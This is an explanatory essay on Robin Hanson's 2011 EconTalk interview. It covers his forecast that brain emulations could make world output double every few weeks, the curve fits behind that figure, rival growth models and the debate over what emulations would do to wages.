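# Robin Hanson's 2011 EconTalk interview on the technological singularity

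## The interview and the ideas it assumes

In January 2011 the economist Robin Hanson was the guest on "Hanson on the Technological Singularity", an episode of EconTalk, a weekly podcast about economics in daily life. He and the host, Russ Roberts, both taught at George Mason University in Virginia. They talked for an hour and 37 minutes about whether new technology could make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now. EconTalk's summary of the episode defines a technological singularity as "a sudden, large increase in the rate of growth due to technological change".

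Hanson's main claim in the interview is that world output, which doubles about every 15 years, could plausibly come to double every two weeks. He thinks the likely route is to "port" a human brain into a computer, where a working copy could think and do jobs. Productivity would jump and the world would become enormously rich. The returns to capital (what the owners of machines, land and buildings earn) and to labor (what workers earn) would change radically. He also defends the result as a good world.

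EconTalk's summary describes the change only as "plausible" and gives no date for it. Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, nevertheless understood Hanson to expect the technology within the next few decades, and attacked that prediction as not remotely plausible.

The episode was out by 3 January, when a blogger at Econlib (2011), the site that publishes EconTalk, recommended the 90-minute interview before listening to it. Hanson had already been on the show to discuss health in May 2007 and signaling in May 2008, according to his list of appearances, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*. The singularity was a stranger subject for the program, and Roberts, the host, gave it a long interview. In *Roberts On Robots*, a blog post from the same week, Hanson noted that it was Roberts's longest podcast in over two years and quoted him as saying, "This may all sound crazy but Robin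 makes it actually sound plausible."

The conversation began with economic history. In *The Singularity and economic history* (5 January 2011), the physicist Steve Hsu found little that was new for people who already followed the subject, but he liked the introductory discussion of past jumps in the growth rate. By about minute 32 the two economists were arguing over whether there is more to a mind than a physical brain, according to a listener's partial transcript in *The Materialism of Limited Toolset* (2011). In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, Dourado describes the latter part as moving from brain emulation to a steep fall in the value of labor. The argument follows the same order. History gives a reason to expect another jump, emulation is a possible cause, and cheap labor would follow from emulation.

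### Robin Hanson

Hanson came to economics late. His university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago, nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology. His work as a programmer included research on artificial intelligence, and he has published on Bayesian classification, in which software uses probability to sort data into groups. Among economists he is best known for prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He has also written papers on very long-term growth and growth given machine intelligence, and in 2016 he expanded the emulation scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*.

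All of this training shows in the interview. When Roberts, who is religious, asked whether the brain might be more than its physical parts, Hanson started from his physics background. When Roberts doubted that cheap machines must lower wages, Hanson answered with supply and demand. He thought the wage question was easier to settle because he saw it as just an application of standard economic theory.

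### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function goes to infinity or is undefined. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity". Later writers have used it for at least three different events, and much of the argument about "the singularity" is between people who mean different ones.

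The oldest of these ideas is the intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 without using the word "singularity". Good argued that if people built a machine better than any human at every intellectual task, it would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine than its makers could, that machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement, because an AI improves the process that makes AI better, so each gain helps produce the next. Good's argument is about the ability of machines and includes no figure for the economy. It works only if each improvement helps enough with the next to make up for the next being harder to find.

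Vernor Vinge, the science fiction author who made the word popular, cared more about what people can foresee. Sean Carroll said on the Mindscape Podcast (2024), shortly after Vinge's death, that Vinge's favorite practice was to extrapolate technology far beyond the present and think through what it would mean for society. That method breaks down when it has to account for minds much smarter than the author's. *The Singularity and the economy* (2011) quotes Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, explaining that Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil call the tipping point a singularity because they believe nobody can predict how the human future unfolds beyond it.

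Kurzweil's version is much more optimistic and includes a date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defines the singularity as change "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed", a definition the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted. He extrapolates from exponential trends in technology, especially computing, and predicts the singularity for 2045. He says on the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that people will by then be able to multiply their intelligence many millions of times.

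In the interview, Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a change in the growth rate of the economy, as he had for over a decade. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asked what it would take to get explosive economic growth, and answered using the supply and demand of investment capital. People ordinarily give up spending today only if they get enough back later, and this impatience limits rates of return and therefore growth. If some technology made investment so profitable that people wanted to invest everything they had, the limit would become the world's total wealth, and growth would switch to a much faster pace. Historical trends suggested to him then that the switch might come in roughly another century and a half. A new technology could bring it sooner, but only by greatly raising the rate of return.

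In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson told engineers to expect a break with the past more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He did not think the cause had to be superhuman, writing that "Machine intelligence on a human level, if not higher, would do nicely."

That remark is probably the easiest way to see how much Hanson differs from Good. A machine exactly as clever as a person, if it were cheap and easy to copy, could produce Hanson's singularity without an intelligence explosion. Hanson differs just as much from Vinge, because he makes detailed forecasts about life after the change. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most emulated minds would be copies of a few hundred very productive humans. If Vinge is right about the limits of foresight, such a forecast is worth very little.

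Hanson's sense also has the advantage that statisticians could check it. If world output starts doubling every year, his singularity has begun, whatever the machines are like inside. The usage has lasted. *Epoch After Hours*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, has a segment on how to detect an "economic singularity". But in 2011 Hanson's sense was already competing with older meanings. One commenter at Econlib was unsure whether Hanson or Kurzweil had invented the concept, and preferred Kurzweil's treatment because it covered nanotechnology and brain scans. The commenter observed that Hanson emphasized growth and employment.

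### Doubling times

The doubling time of a steadily growing quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. If something doubles every $T$ years, its growth in one year is

$$g = 2^{1/T} - 1.$$

When growth is slow, dividing 70 by the doubling time in years gives roughly the yearly growth in percent. Three doubling times matter most for the interview.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | $100 of output becomes, after a year |
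|---|---|---|
| 900 years | about 0.08% | $100.08 |
| 15 years | about 4.7% | $104.73 |
| 2 weeks | about 67 million-fold | about $6.7 billion |

The figures of 900 and 15 years come from a paper by Hanson that Hsu quotes at length. The 15-year figure is for total world product (average wealth per person times the number of people) over roughly the last century, while the 900-year figure is for the population in the farming era. Hanson can compare them because he holds that wealth per farmer stayed close to subsistence, in which case the economy grew about as fast as the population.

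The last row of the table follows from compounding. If output doubled every two weeks, it would double 26 times in a year, growing by a factor of $2^{26}$, or 67,108,864. The growth rate would rise by a much smaller factor, about 390, because the current doubling time of 15 years contains about 390 two-week periods. The economy would grow by about 5.1 percent a day, slightly more than it now grows in a year. After a month it would be four or five times its starting size.

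Output could not physically keep doubling every two weeks for long, since fifteen years at that pace would multiply it by a number with 118 digits. Hanson's forecast therefore makes sense only for a short period, though that period could include many doublings. Output would also never become infinite, because a quantity that doubles every two weeks is finite on every date. Hanson's singularity is therefore not one in the mathematician's sense, which would require the doubling time itself to keep shrinking. If the next doubling took 15 years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 30 years. Hanson's argument requires only a jump from one steady growth rate to a higher one.

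### Growth modes, ems and local foom

Hanson uses the term "growth mode" for a long era in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady interval. He counts three so far, and dates the start of foraging with culture to a few million years ago, farming to about ten thousand years ago, and industry to a few hundred years ago. He defines a singularity as the passage from one growth mode to the next, so the farming and industrial revolutions also qualify.

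Hanson proposes whole brain emulation as the source of the coming singularity. An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to respond as that brain would, and a running emulation is called an em. In a comment under Hsu's post, Hanson listed the three technologies it requires, which are scans, big computers and cell models. The scan records which cells a brain has, what state they are in and how they connect. The cell models specify how each kind of cell turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends. The computer then runs all the cell models together, connected as in the scan. Hanson added that the transition would be more disruptive if the cell models were ready last. He gave no reason in the comment, but a plausible one is that computers would by then be cheap and plentiful, so the first working em could be copied many times almost at once.

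This route is attractive because its builders would need to understand little about intelligence. A programmer who writes an AI from scratch needs some idea of how intelligence works, while someone who copies a brain needs to know only how its parts behave. The copy would have the original's wants as well as its skills. Hanson told Horgan that ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans.

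Hanson's talk of "porting" the brain annoyed Lee, a programmer-minded listener. To port software, Lee pointed out, is to modify a program that one understands so that it runs on a different kind of machine, and Hanson proposes neither to understand the brain nor to modify it. The right word is emulation, in which one machine reproduces the behavior of another exactly, as when a modern computer runs old console games. Lee also argued that the brain cannot be emulated. Engineers can emulate a console because its designers wrote down which details matter, but nobody designed the brain, so scientists can only simulate it, as they simulate the weather, with errors that grow. Hanson's scenario does not require exact emulation, though. An em that drifted from its original could still do the original's job if it remained a competent mind.

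The effect of ems on wages depends on whether they substitute for workers or complement them. A machine substitutes for a worker when it does the same task, and it complements a worker when it makes the worker's task more valuable. An excavator substitutes for men with shovels and complements the engineer who plans the foundations, since she can finish more buildings in a year. Most machines in history have done some of each. An em is unusual because it could in principle do any mental work that a person can, including the work that earlier machines made more valuable. Roberts objected that some kinds of labor would still be complements and would gain. Hanson replied that, all things considered, wages would probably fall.

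"Foom", a term from outside the episode, is slang for a very fast rise in an AI's ability. In a local foom, the rise is confined to a single AI or small team, which then outstrips the rest of the world. Hanson argued against expecting this in a long exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Neither EconTalk's summary nor Hanson's post about his talk with Roberts mentions the topic. It is relevant here because an economy could come to double every two weeks in two very different ways. Millions of competing firms and machines could grow together, or one machine could pull away from everybody else.

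Hanson makes three claims about the future, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others were right. First, he thinks earlier jumps in growth suggest that world output could come to double about every two weeks. Second, he considers brain emulations a likely cause of such a jump, and expects them to push human wages down even as total wealth soared. Third, he expects the gains to spread through the whole economy, so that one AI improving itself in isolation would be unlikely to overtake the world.

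## The forecast that the economy could double in weeks

Hanson's growth forecast takes the outside view, meaning that he predicts from the record of earlier jumps in growth without first modeling how the next one would work. He gave the simplest version in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article. Two million years ago there were about 10,000 proto-humans, and when farming began, about 10,000 years ago, there were about 4 million people. That is a 400-fold rise, or between eight and nine doublings. If growth was steady, each doubling took about 230,000 years, which Hanson rounds to a quarter of a million. With a doubling time of 900 years, growth under farming was some 250 times as fast as under hunting. Under industry, the doubling time fell to 15 years, making growth 60 times as fast as under farming.

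If another jump were like these two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson concluded that the economy would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month", but dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a range of a little over three weeks to three months. The two-week figure from the interview is outside that range. The missing step is in an older, more technical paper.

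### Two fits to the same history

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson started from a history of world output by the economist Brad De Long. Because nobody measured output in the Stone Age, De Long took population estimates and inferred income per person from population growth, assuming that income and population growth rise together when people live near subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures, which dated from 1960, with newer estimates of ten thousand people at 2 million BC and half a million at around 750,000 BC. That left him with 54 data points.

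He first treated world output $W$ as a sum of terms that each grow at a steady rate:

$$W(t) = \sum_i c_i \, 2^{t/T_i}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the doubling time of growth mode $i$, and $c_i$ is its size at time zero. A fast mode can start too small to notice and still become nearly the whole economy. Hanson needed four terms for a good fit. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no recognizable era and seems only to smooth the curve's transition from farming to industry.

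To get rid of it he replaced the sum with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form, which economists use to describe how easily one thing can stand in for another:

$$C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}.$$

The old mode contributes $x$ and the new mode $y$, while $a$ sets how sharply the economy passes from one to the other. At $a = 1$ this is the ordinary sum. When $a$ is very large, $C$ is just the bigger of the two, so the economy switches at once. For three modes Hanson nested the formula, combining hunting with farming and then the result with industry. The effect of $a$ is easiest to see in the growth rate, which is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes:

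$$g = \frac{x^a g_x + y^a g_y}{x^a + y^a}.$$

When $a$ is close to zero, the weights barely change even as $y$ grows to many times $x$, so the transition takes centuries. Hanson's best fit gives $a = 2.4$ for the shift from hunting to farming and $a = 0.094$ for the shift from farming to industry. He takes the high value as a sign that farming replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labor, and the low value as a sign that farming and industry complemented each other.

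| | Sum of exponentials | CES fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting doubles every | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming doubles every | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed middle term | 58 years | none |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Next mode would double every | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

### Where the two weeks comes from

In the CES fit, the economy's doubling time is falling toward industry's 6.3 years. Industry does not become the larger part of the economy until 2020, so the 15-year doubling time that economists observe reflects an unfinished transition. Putting Hanson's parameters into the growth-rate formula gives a doubling time of about 16 years in 1980 and 12.5 years in 2020.

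Hanson then divided 6.3 years by the size of each past jump. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming, which gives doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He got a third value, 2.1 weeks, by counting the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode, in which the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. Using 6.3 years also corrects the arithmetic in the 2008 article, which gives only the figure of 15 years. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 to 250 gives nine days to five and a half weeks, close to the article's "a week to a month".

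The two best-known numbers in the forecast come from different fits. The steady 15-year doubling time for the industrial era comes from the sum of exponentials, which allows the next doubling time to be anything from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's first announcement of the idea, a June 1998 mailing-list message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a range of one month to four years. The narrow range around two weeks comes from the CES fit, whose total squared error is only 8.5 percent lower than that of the sum of exponentials, with the same number of free parameters.

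The CES fit also implies that growth should still be accelerating, which can now be checked. By the formula above, world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. It doubled, according to the series that David Roodman, a researcher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compiled for *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). The comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson, because De Long's series includes an extra quadrupling since 1800 to allow for better products. Spreading that adjustment evenly over the two centuries raises actual growth to about 2.3-fold, still well below the predicted 2.7-fold.

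Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, doubted the 6.3-year doubling time in his reply to an early draft, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Finney 2000), because the American stock market had doubled about every 15 to 20 years for most of the century. He also asked how farming could still outweigh industry. Hanson accepts in the paper that his labels cannot be taken literally, and that much of today's non-farm economy would have to count as the old mode. He suggests that the new mode might really be science, though he calls his evidence weak. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the economy took about a century to double, and the number of American engineers doubled every ten years.

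### When the next jump is due

Hanson estimated the date of the next jump by counting how many times the economy had doubled in each era. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he counted nine doublings under hunting, seven under farming and, by 2008, ten under industry. If eras last a similar number of doublings, the next jump was already overdue. Animal brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and based on that comparison he expected the jump by around 2075.

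The 2075 date also depends on the CES fit. Six more doublings at 15 years each would have ended in 2098. They fit into the 67 years before 2075 only if growth speeds up, as it does in the CES formula. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, roughly 19 years per doubling, the sixteenth doubling would come in about 2122.

The paper contains many more dates. The next transition falls in 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2067, 2072, 2075, 2120 or 2162, depending on the fit, which past era is the guide and how one counts a doubling. Three of those dates had already passed when Hanson wrote. The range covers about two centuries, so the method is not much help in predicting when the transition will happen.

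Hanson refitted both models, the sum of exponentials and the CES model, to the data up to 1900 to see what they would have forecast for the next hundred years. The sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in output, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The CES model forecast only a 22-fold rise because it put industry's takeover at 2060 instead of 2020, although its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years instead of 6.3). He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

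This is a fair test of whether the method can extend a jump that has already begun, since industrial growth was well under way by 1900, but it doesn't test whether the method can foresee a new one. That would require a forecast made in 1700, based on farming's doubling time of 909 years and the two earlier jumps in the growth rate, of about 150 and 246 times. Hanson's rule would then have predicted an economy that doubled every four to six years. The forecaster would have been right to expect a huge speed-up, and so would have done better than almost anyone else alive. But world output has settled into doubling about every 15 years, so the predicted growth was too fast, unless the CES fit is right and the rest of the speed-up is still to come.

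If a jump did come, there would be little warning. Hanson estimated in 2008 that, if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold over the next two years. A sector that doubled every two weeks could grow from a billionth of the economy to all of it in about 60 weeks, so the fact that no part of today's economy is growing nearly that fast is very weak evidence against a jump in the 2030s.

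### A sample of two, or three

Two jumps are hardly a pattern. Even if each jump is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, as the extrapolation assumes, a third would fall between the first two only one time in three, since each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. Counting brain growth gives three past jumps, and the next would then fall inside their range half the time. So the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which Hanson calls "a remarkably precise estimate", would be wrong half the time even if there is another jump and every number behind the estimate is correct. Including brain growth is also doubtful, since Hanson notes that it isn't obviously growth in world product.

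Hanson replies that past transitions are among the few concrete guides anybody has. In 2008 he wrote that nobody should be confident that every pattern will continue, but "it strikes me as pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see." He adds in the paper that forecasts of the earlier jumps would have sounded just as fantastic. This seems right as a defense of taking a large jump seriously, but it doesn't support the specific figure of two weeks.

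The prehistoric numbers are also weak. Roodman checked Hanson's sources and found problems with both population figures. The ten thousand people at 2 million BC come from genetic evidence about the breeding population that modern humans descend from, which may have been only part of the population then alive. The half million at 750,000 BC appears to come from a multiplication error, since the area and density in the original source give 9.65 million. Roodman also distrusts De Long's method of inferring income, because it applies a relation from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when much of the world was escaping subsistence, to earlier periods when almost everyone still lived at that level. For the years from 1 to 1000, the method shows average income rising from $404 to $494, while later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison show a slight fall.

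This damages the forecast less than one might think. Finney's message preserves the results that Hanson got with the old population figures, in which hunting doubled every 130,000 years and farming grew about 140 times as fast, instead of 246 times. Those results still lead to a doubling time of roughly two weeks, the same number as in the early draft. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise reports that its overall conclusions do not seem sensitive to the population estimates before 10,000 BC. The revision did make the pattern more regular. The old figures gave a still slower mode before hunting, and the jump between those two was only about tenfold. A jump of that size today would give a doubling time of around seven months. Only after the revision could Hanson (2000), in a post to the same thread, say that each mode had grown over a hundred times faster than its predecessor.

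Hanson concedes that the data on early eras are "pretty poor", and has proposed testing the model against archaeology instead. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he noted that many scholars believed in a sudden revolution in human behavior about 50,000 years ago. His model doesn't allow for one, because it requires growth to have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago. He then cited new evidence for gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artifacts typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't measure a doubling time, and gradual change fits his main rivals' accounts at least as well.

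### Other curves

Those rivals describe economic history as one long acceleration, without separate modes. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, examines the version the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, and ideas can feed more people. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, and output becomes infinite on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and got a "doomsday" of Friday, 13 November 2026.

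Hanson compared his fits with a curve of this kind, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for his own models. But his models have eight adjustable numbers and the simple curve has three, so they would be expected to fit better. A comment in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* makes the more general criticism that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never measured goodness of fit systematically. That requires an explicit account of how random shocks affect history, so that errors in the model can be distinguished from chance.

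Roodman's paper supplies one. He models the growth rate of output $y$ roughly as

$$\frac{\dot y}{y} = s\,y^{B} + \delta + \text{noise},$$

where $s$ reflects how much output society puts back into its ability to produce, $\delta$ is a constant drift such as depreciation, and $B$ measures how strongly size feeds growth. If $B$ were zero, growth would be steady. The noise acts at every instant and carries forward, so that a plague or an early invention can shift everything after it. Roodman then chose the values that made each observation since 10,000 BC most likely given the one before it. He found $B = 0.55$, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Run forward from 2019, the model makes an explosion to infinity practically certain, with a median date of 2047.

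Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks. In one simulation he let growth deplete natural resources, and output rose and then crashed to zero. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicts, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the predictions. When Roodman used De Long's figures only up to 2000, the median predicted date for the explosion was 2022.

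Hanson's theory of steady growth modes explains a long stretch of even growth better than Roodman's model, in which it is an anomaly, because growth should be even in the middle of a mode. Hanson loses this advantage if he keeps his forecast of a two-week doubling time, because the CES fit behind that forecast also requires growth to be speeding up now.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, offered a reason for the flattening in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021). He argued that for most of history more output led to more people and so to more ideas, which made growth accelerate. This loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. It could start again if AI systems did the work of people, since more output would then buy more AI. Davidson thought growth above 30 percent a year was plausible by 2100 but far from certain. This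 gives Hanson only limited support, because an economy growing 30 percent a year takes more than two and a half years to double.

Even steady percentage growth may be too optimistic a baseline. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Economists normally assume that it compounds like interest. The paper compared that model with one in which productivity rises by a constant amount each year. It used each model to forecast ten years ahead from earlier data only, and updated the probability of each as the results came in. On American data from 1890 to 2022, almost all the probability went to the constant-amount model. The compounding model also did worse in most of 23 countries, with errors 30 to 60 percent larger.

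Since 1947 American productivity has risen each year by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. At that pace the first doubling takes 40 years and the next takes 80, with each later doubling taking twice as long as the one before. This result covers productivity in particular countries over 130 years, so it doesn't show how world output grew under farming. It is also compatible with jumps in the yearly gain. The American gain roughly tripled between about 1930 and 1950, which neither model predicted. If small constant gains occasionally jumped to larger ones, the result would still be a sequence of growth modes, but growth within each mode would be linear instead of exponential.

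Growth forecasts therefore depend heavily on which historical record a forecaster starts from. Davidson contrasts 150 years of steady growth in the richest countries with 10,000 years of acceleration, and gives more weight to the short record for the near future and to the long one for the distant future. The economists in the survey he cites had seen only twentieth-century growth rates before they answered, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year to 2100. Forecasts of what AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade still range from 0.1 to 30 percent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes this range to three assumptions. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones expects AI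 to keep improving very rapidly but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to bottlenecks, the slow steps that limit the rest of production however good the machines get.

Hanson made a version of the bottleneck argument in 2008. He argued that the economy has so many parts that even a very large gain in one of them does little for the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would only lower the cost of capital used in manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of American output. A new growth mode would need an innovation that affected nearly every part of the economy at once. The only candidate he could find was a substitute for human labor, which earns about two-thirds of all income in rich countries.

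## Brain emulations, growth and wages

Hanson expected the substitute for labor to be a copied brain because he doubted that anyone would soon design a machine mind from scratch. He discussed the alternatives in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article. Some people hoped that a new Einstein would find a general theory of intelligence. Others thought smart machines would arrive soon after computers matched the brain's processing power, or once a machine knew enough to read and absorb everything people had written. Cyc, a database whose builders had spent 23 years entering common-sense facts mostly by hand, was an attempt to give a machine that much knowledge. Hanson found these ideas interesting but unlikely to work any time soon. He guessed that the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century was to stop trying to understand the mind, at least for now, and copy the brain.

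Brain emulation requires scanners, computers and models of brain cells. Hanson thought the scanners and computers would be fast and cheap enough in a few decades if trends continued, but the cell models might take longer. He was hopeful about the models because researchers had already modeled some parts of neurons with modest effort, and he saw no reason why the other parts should be harder. His examples were far smaller than a human brain, though. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland had modeled about 10,000 rat neurons, and a team in Stockholm had simulated 8 million neurons. A human brain has about 100 billion by Lee's count, over 12,000 times as many as the Stockholm simulation.

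In a comment at Econlib (2011) that October, Hanson predicted a sudden speedup within a century but said it was not close. Steve Hsu, in *The Singularity and economic history*, agreed that emulation was the most plausible route and thought it might take well over 50 years, even with enough computing power. He preferred emulation because evolution had already done the part that needs the most computation. He pointed out that most estimates of the computing power AI requires include only what is needed to run a brain, and omit what it would take to evolve one.

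Lee's objection about growing errors is most serious for the cell models, since each neuron is a complex biological system. An em that drifts from its original can still do its job, but if the cell models are bad enough, the emulated brain might not be able to think at all.

Roberts had a more basic doubt about whether the brain is only physical, and could imagine something in it that nobody can observe. Hanson replied that brains consist of cells that signal each other, and that the cells are made of the same familiar matter as everything else. Scientists know well how such parts interact locally, even if they usually can't calculate the large-scale result. A good enough model of the parts and their connections must therefore reproduce what the whole brain does. Hanson's economic argument requires only that the model behave like the original. An em that wrote the same legal briefs as the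 original lawyer would compete for the same clients whether or not it had a soul, so Roberts's doubt matters to the forecast only if the unobservable part affects the briefs.

### From machine workers to fast growth

In 2008, Hanson himself raised the objection that machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing explosive growth, and he gave three reasons why human-level machines would be different. First, a factory can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can produce a human one. Second, the cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so once most workers are computers, the cost of making a worker falls just as fast. Third, a faster-growing economy uses more computers and spends more on improving them, so they improve even faster.

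Hanson thought the first effect could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. A quadrupling would cut the doubling time from 15 years to just under four. Growth would have to speed up about another hundredfold to bring the doubling time down to two weeks, and he did not quantify the other two effects.

A simple calculation shows how brain emulations, or ems, might make growth very fast. Hanson guessed that the first em could cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth copy thousands or less. If a copy costs $3,000 and does work worth $1,500 a week after paying for its electricity, it earns back its price in two weeks. If its owner spends all the income on more copies, their number doubles every two weeks. But the value of each copy's work will fall if the number of copies keeps doubling while the number of offices, power stations and factories does not. The whole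 economy can grow at this pace only if the machines can reproduce everything they work with just as quickly.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tried to estimate how quickly that could happen. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took equally long, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. He settled on a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book, based on this and the historical pattern.

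Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, quoted the passage in a list of ten criticisms at Econlib and called Hanson's case for such growth "astoundingly weak". He thought hundreds of bottlenecks would slow it down, from zoning rules to natural resources. Even the country with the friendliest laws, where an em economy might start, would have plenty of obstacles. And if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. The printer example also seems too favorable to Hanson because it starts with a finished printer and a supply of materials, leaving out the work of expanding the mines, chip factories and power grid behind them.

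### When machines lower wages

Hanson pictures the tasks in an economy as a landscape partly covered by sea. Machines do the tasks under water, and people do those on high ground, such as gourmet cooking. The sea rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. Machines then replace people at the newly flooded tasks and complement people doing the tasks still on dry land, so wages can rise or fall. Mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and car designers. Hanson says the gains have mostly outweighed the losses so far.

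He expected this to change if the sea reached a wide plateau, where a small further rise would flood a huge number of tasks at once. Ems would create such a plateau because an em is about as good at most things as the person it came from. Once ems are cheap enough to replace people at one task, they are almost cheap enough to replace them at most others.

In the interview, Roberts did not accept that cheap machines must lower wages, just as he did not think cheap immigrants do. Hanson answered with an extreme case, in which the country has open borders and trillions of foreigners would gladly take jobs there at $1 an hour. Wages would then drop to that level. Economists call such a supply of labor very elastic, because employers can hire far more workers without raising wages. Roberts still expected complementary workers to gain, and thought the secondary effects were too complicated for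 such a simple conclusion.

Suppose a firm sells reports for $40 each. A report takes one hour of drafting and one hour of checking, and the firm pays $20 for each hour. Then a machine appears that can draft for $1 an hour, and later one that can also check.

| | Drafter's hourly wage | Checker's hourly wage | Price of a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do both tasks | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| Machines draft | $1 | up to $39 | $40 |
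| Machines do both tasks | $1 | $1 | $2 |

When machines only draft, a human drafter can't charge more than $1. Checkers are then the scarce input, and firms will pay them up to $39 an hour as long as customers still pay $40. Drafters who can retrain as checkers gain too, unless the extra reports push the price down too far. Roberts is right about this stage, but once machines can also check, they have no human task left to complement, and Hanson is right. Hanson's older paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models the same sequence, in which wages first rise with computer productivity and can later fall.

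A dollar does buy more in the last stage, because reports have become cheap. An hour's work still pays for half a report, as it did at the start, but the worker can afford less of whatever machines can't make plentiful, above all land. A reader of Hanson's post about the interview objected that wages had not dropped when machines replaced muscles around 1900, or when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s. This is consistent with Hanson's model, because machines had not yet taken over most human tasks in either period. That history is good evidence about partial automation but weak evidence about what happens when machines can do nearly everything.

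In 2008 Hanson allowed that machines might not take over every job. Some rich people might still want human servants and entertainers, whose wages could rise. If machines did take over every job, most people could no longer live on their wages.

### Owners and ems

People could then live on what they owned. Hanson expected the wealth of people who own real estate, or businesses that build or supply machines, to grow about as fast as the economy. Even a small part of that wealth would let humans live comfortably. In *The Age of Em* he hopes that ordinary humans will become the new world's retirees, because as a group they start out owning everything. But a group can be rich while many of its members own nothing. An Econlib reader pointed out in 2011 that people are born with no money and usually accumulate it by working, so a world with little work would depend heavily on inheritance.

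Ems would earn close to subsistence wages, since owners could keep making copies until another copy barely paid for itself. Hanson defends this outcome, arguing that nearly all humans lived at subsistence until a few hundred years ago, and that ems would do so without hunger, sickness or physical exhaustion. Most would have mentally challenging work, good entertainment and a comfortable retirement. Because nearly all of them would be poor, poverty would not carry the stigma it has in a rich society.

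Caplan didn't find this comforting. He wrote that no middle-class parent would feel better about a child's poverty on hearing that most animals have lived just as badly. He also asked why owners would not use pain to make ems work harder. Hanson answers in the book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan replied that free workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and fear motivated them very effectively. Caplan's argument seems stronger if ems are property. Hanson left their legal status open in 2008 and expected it to depend on local politics.

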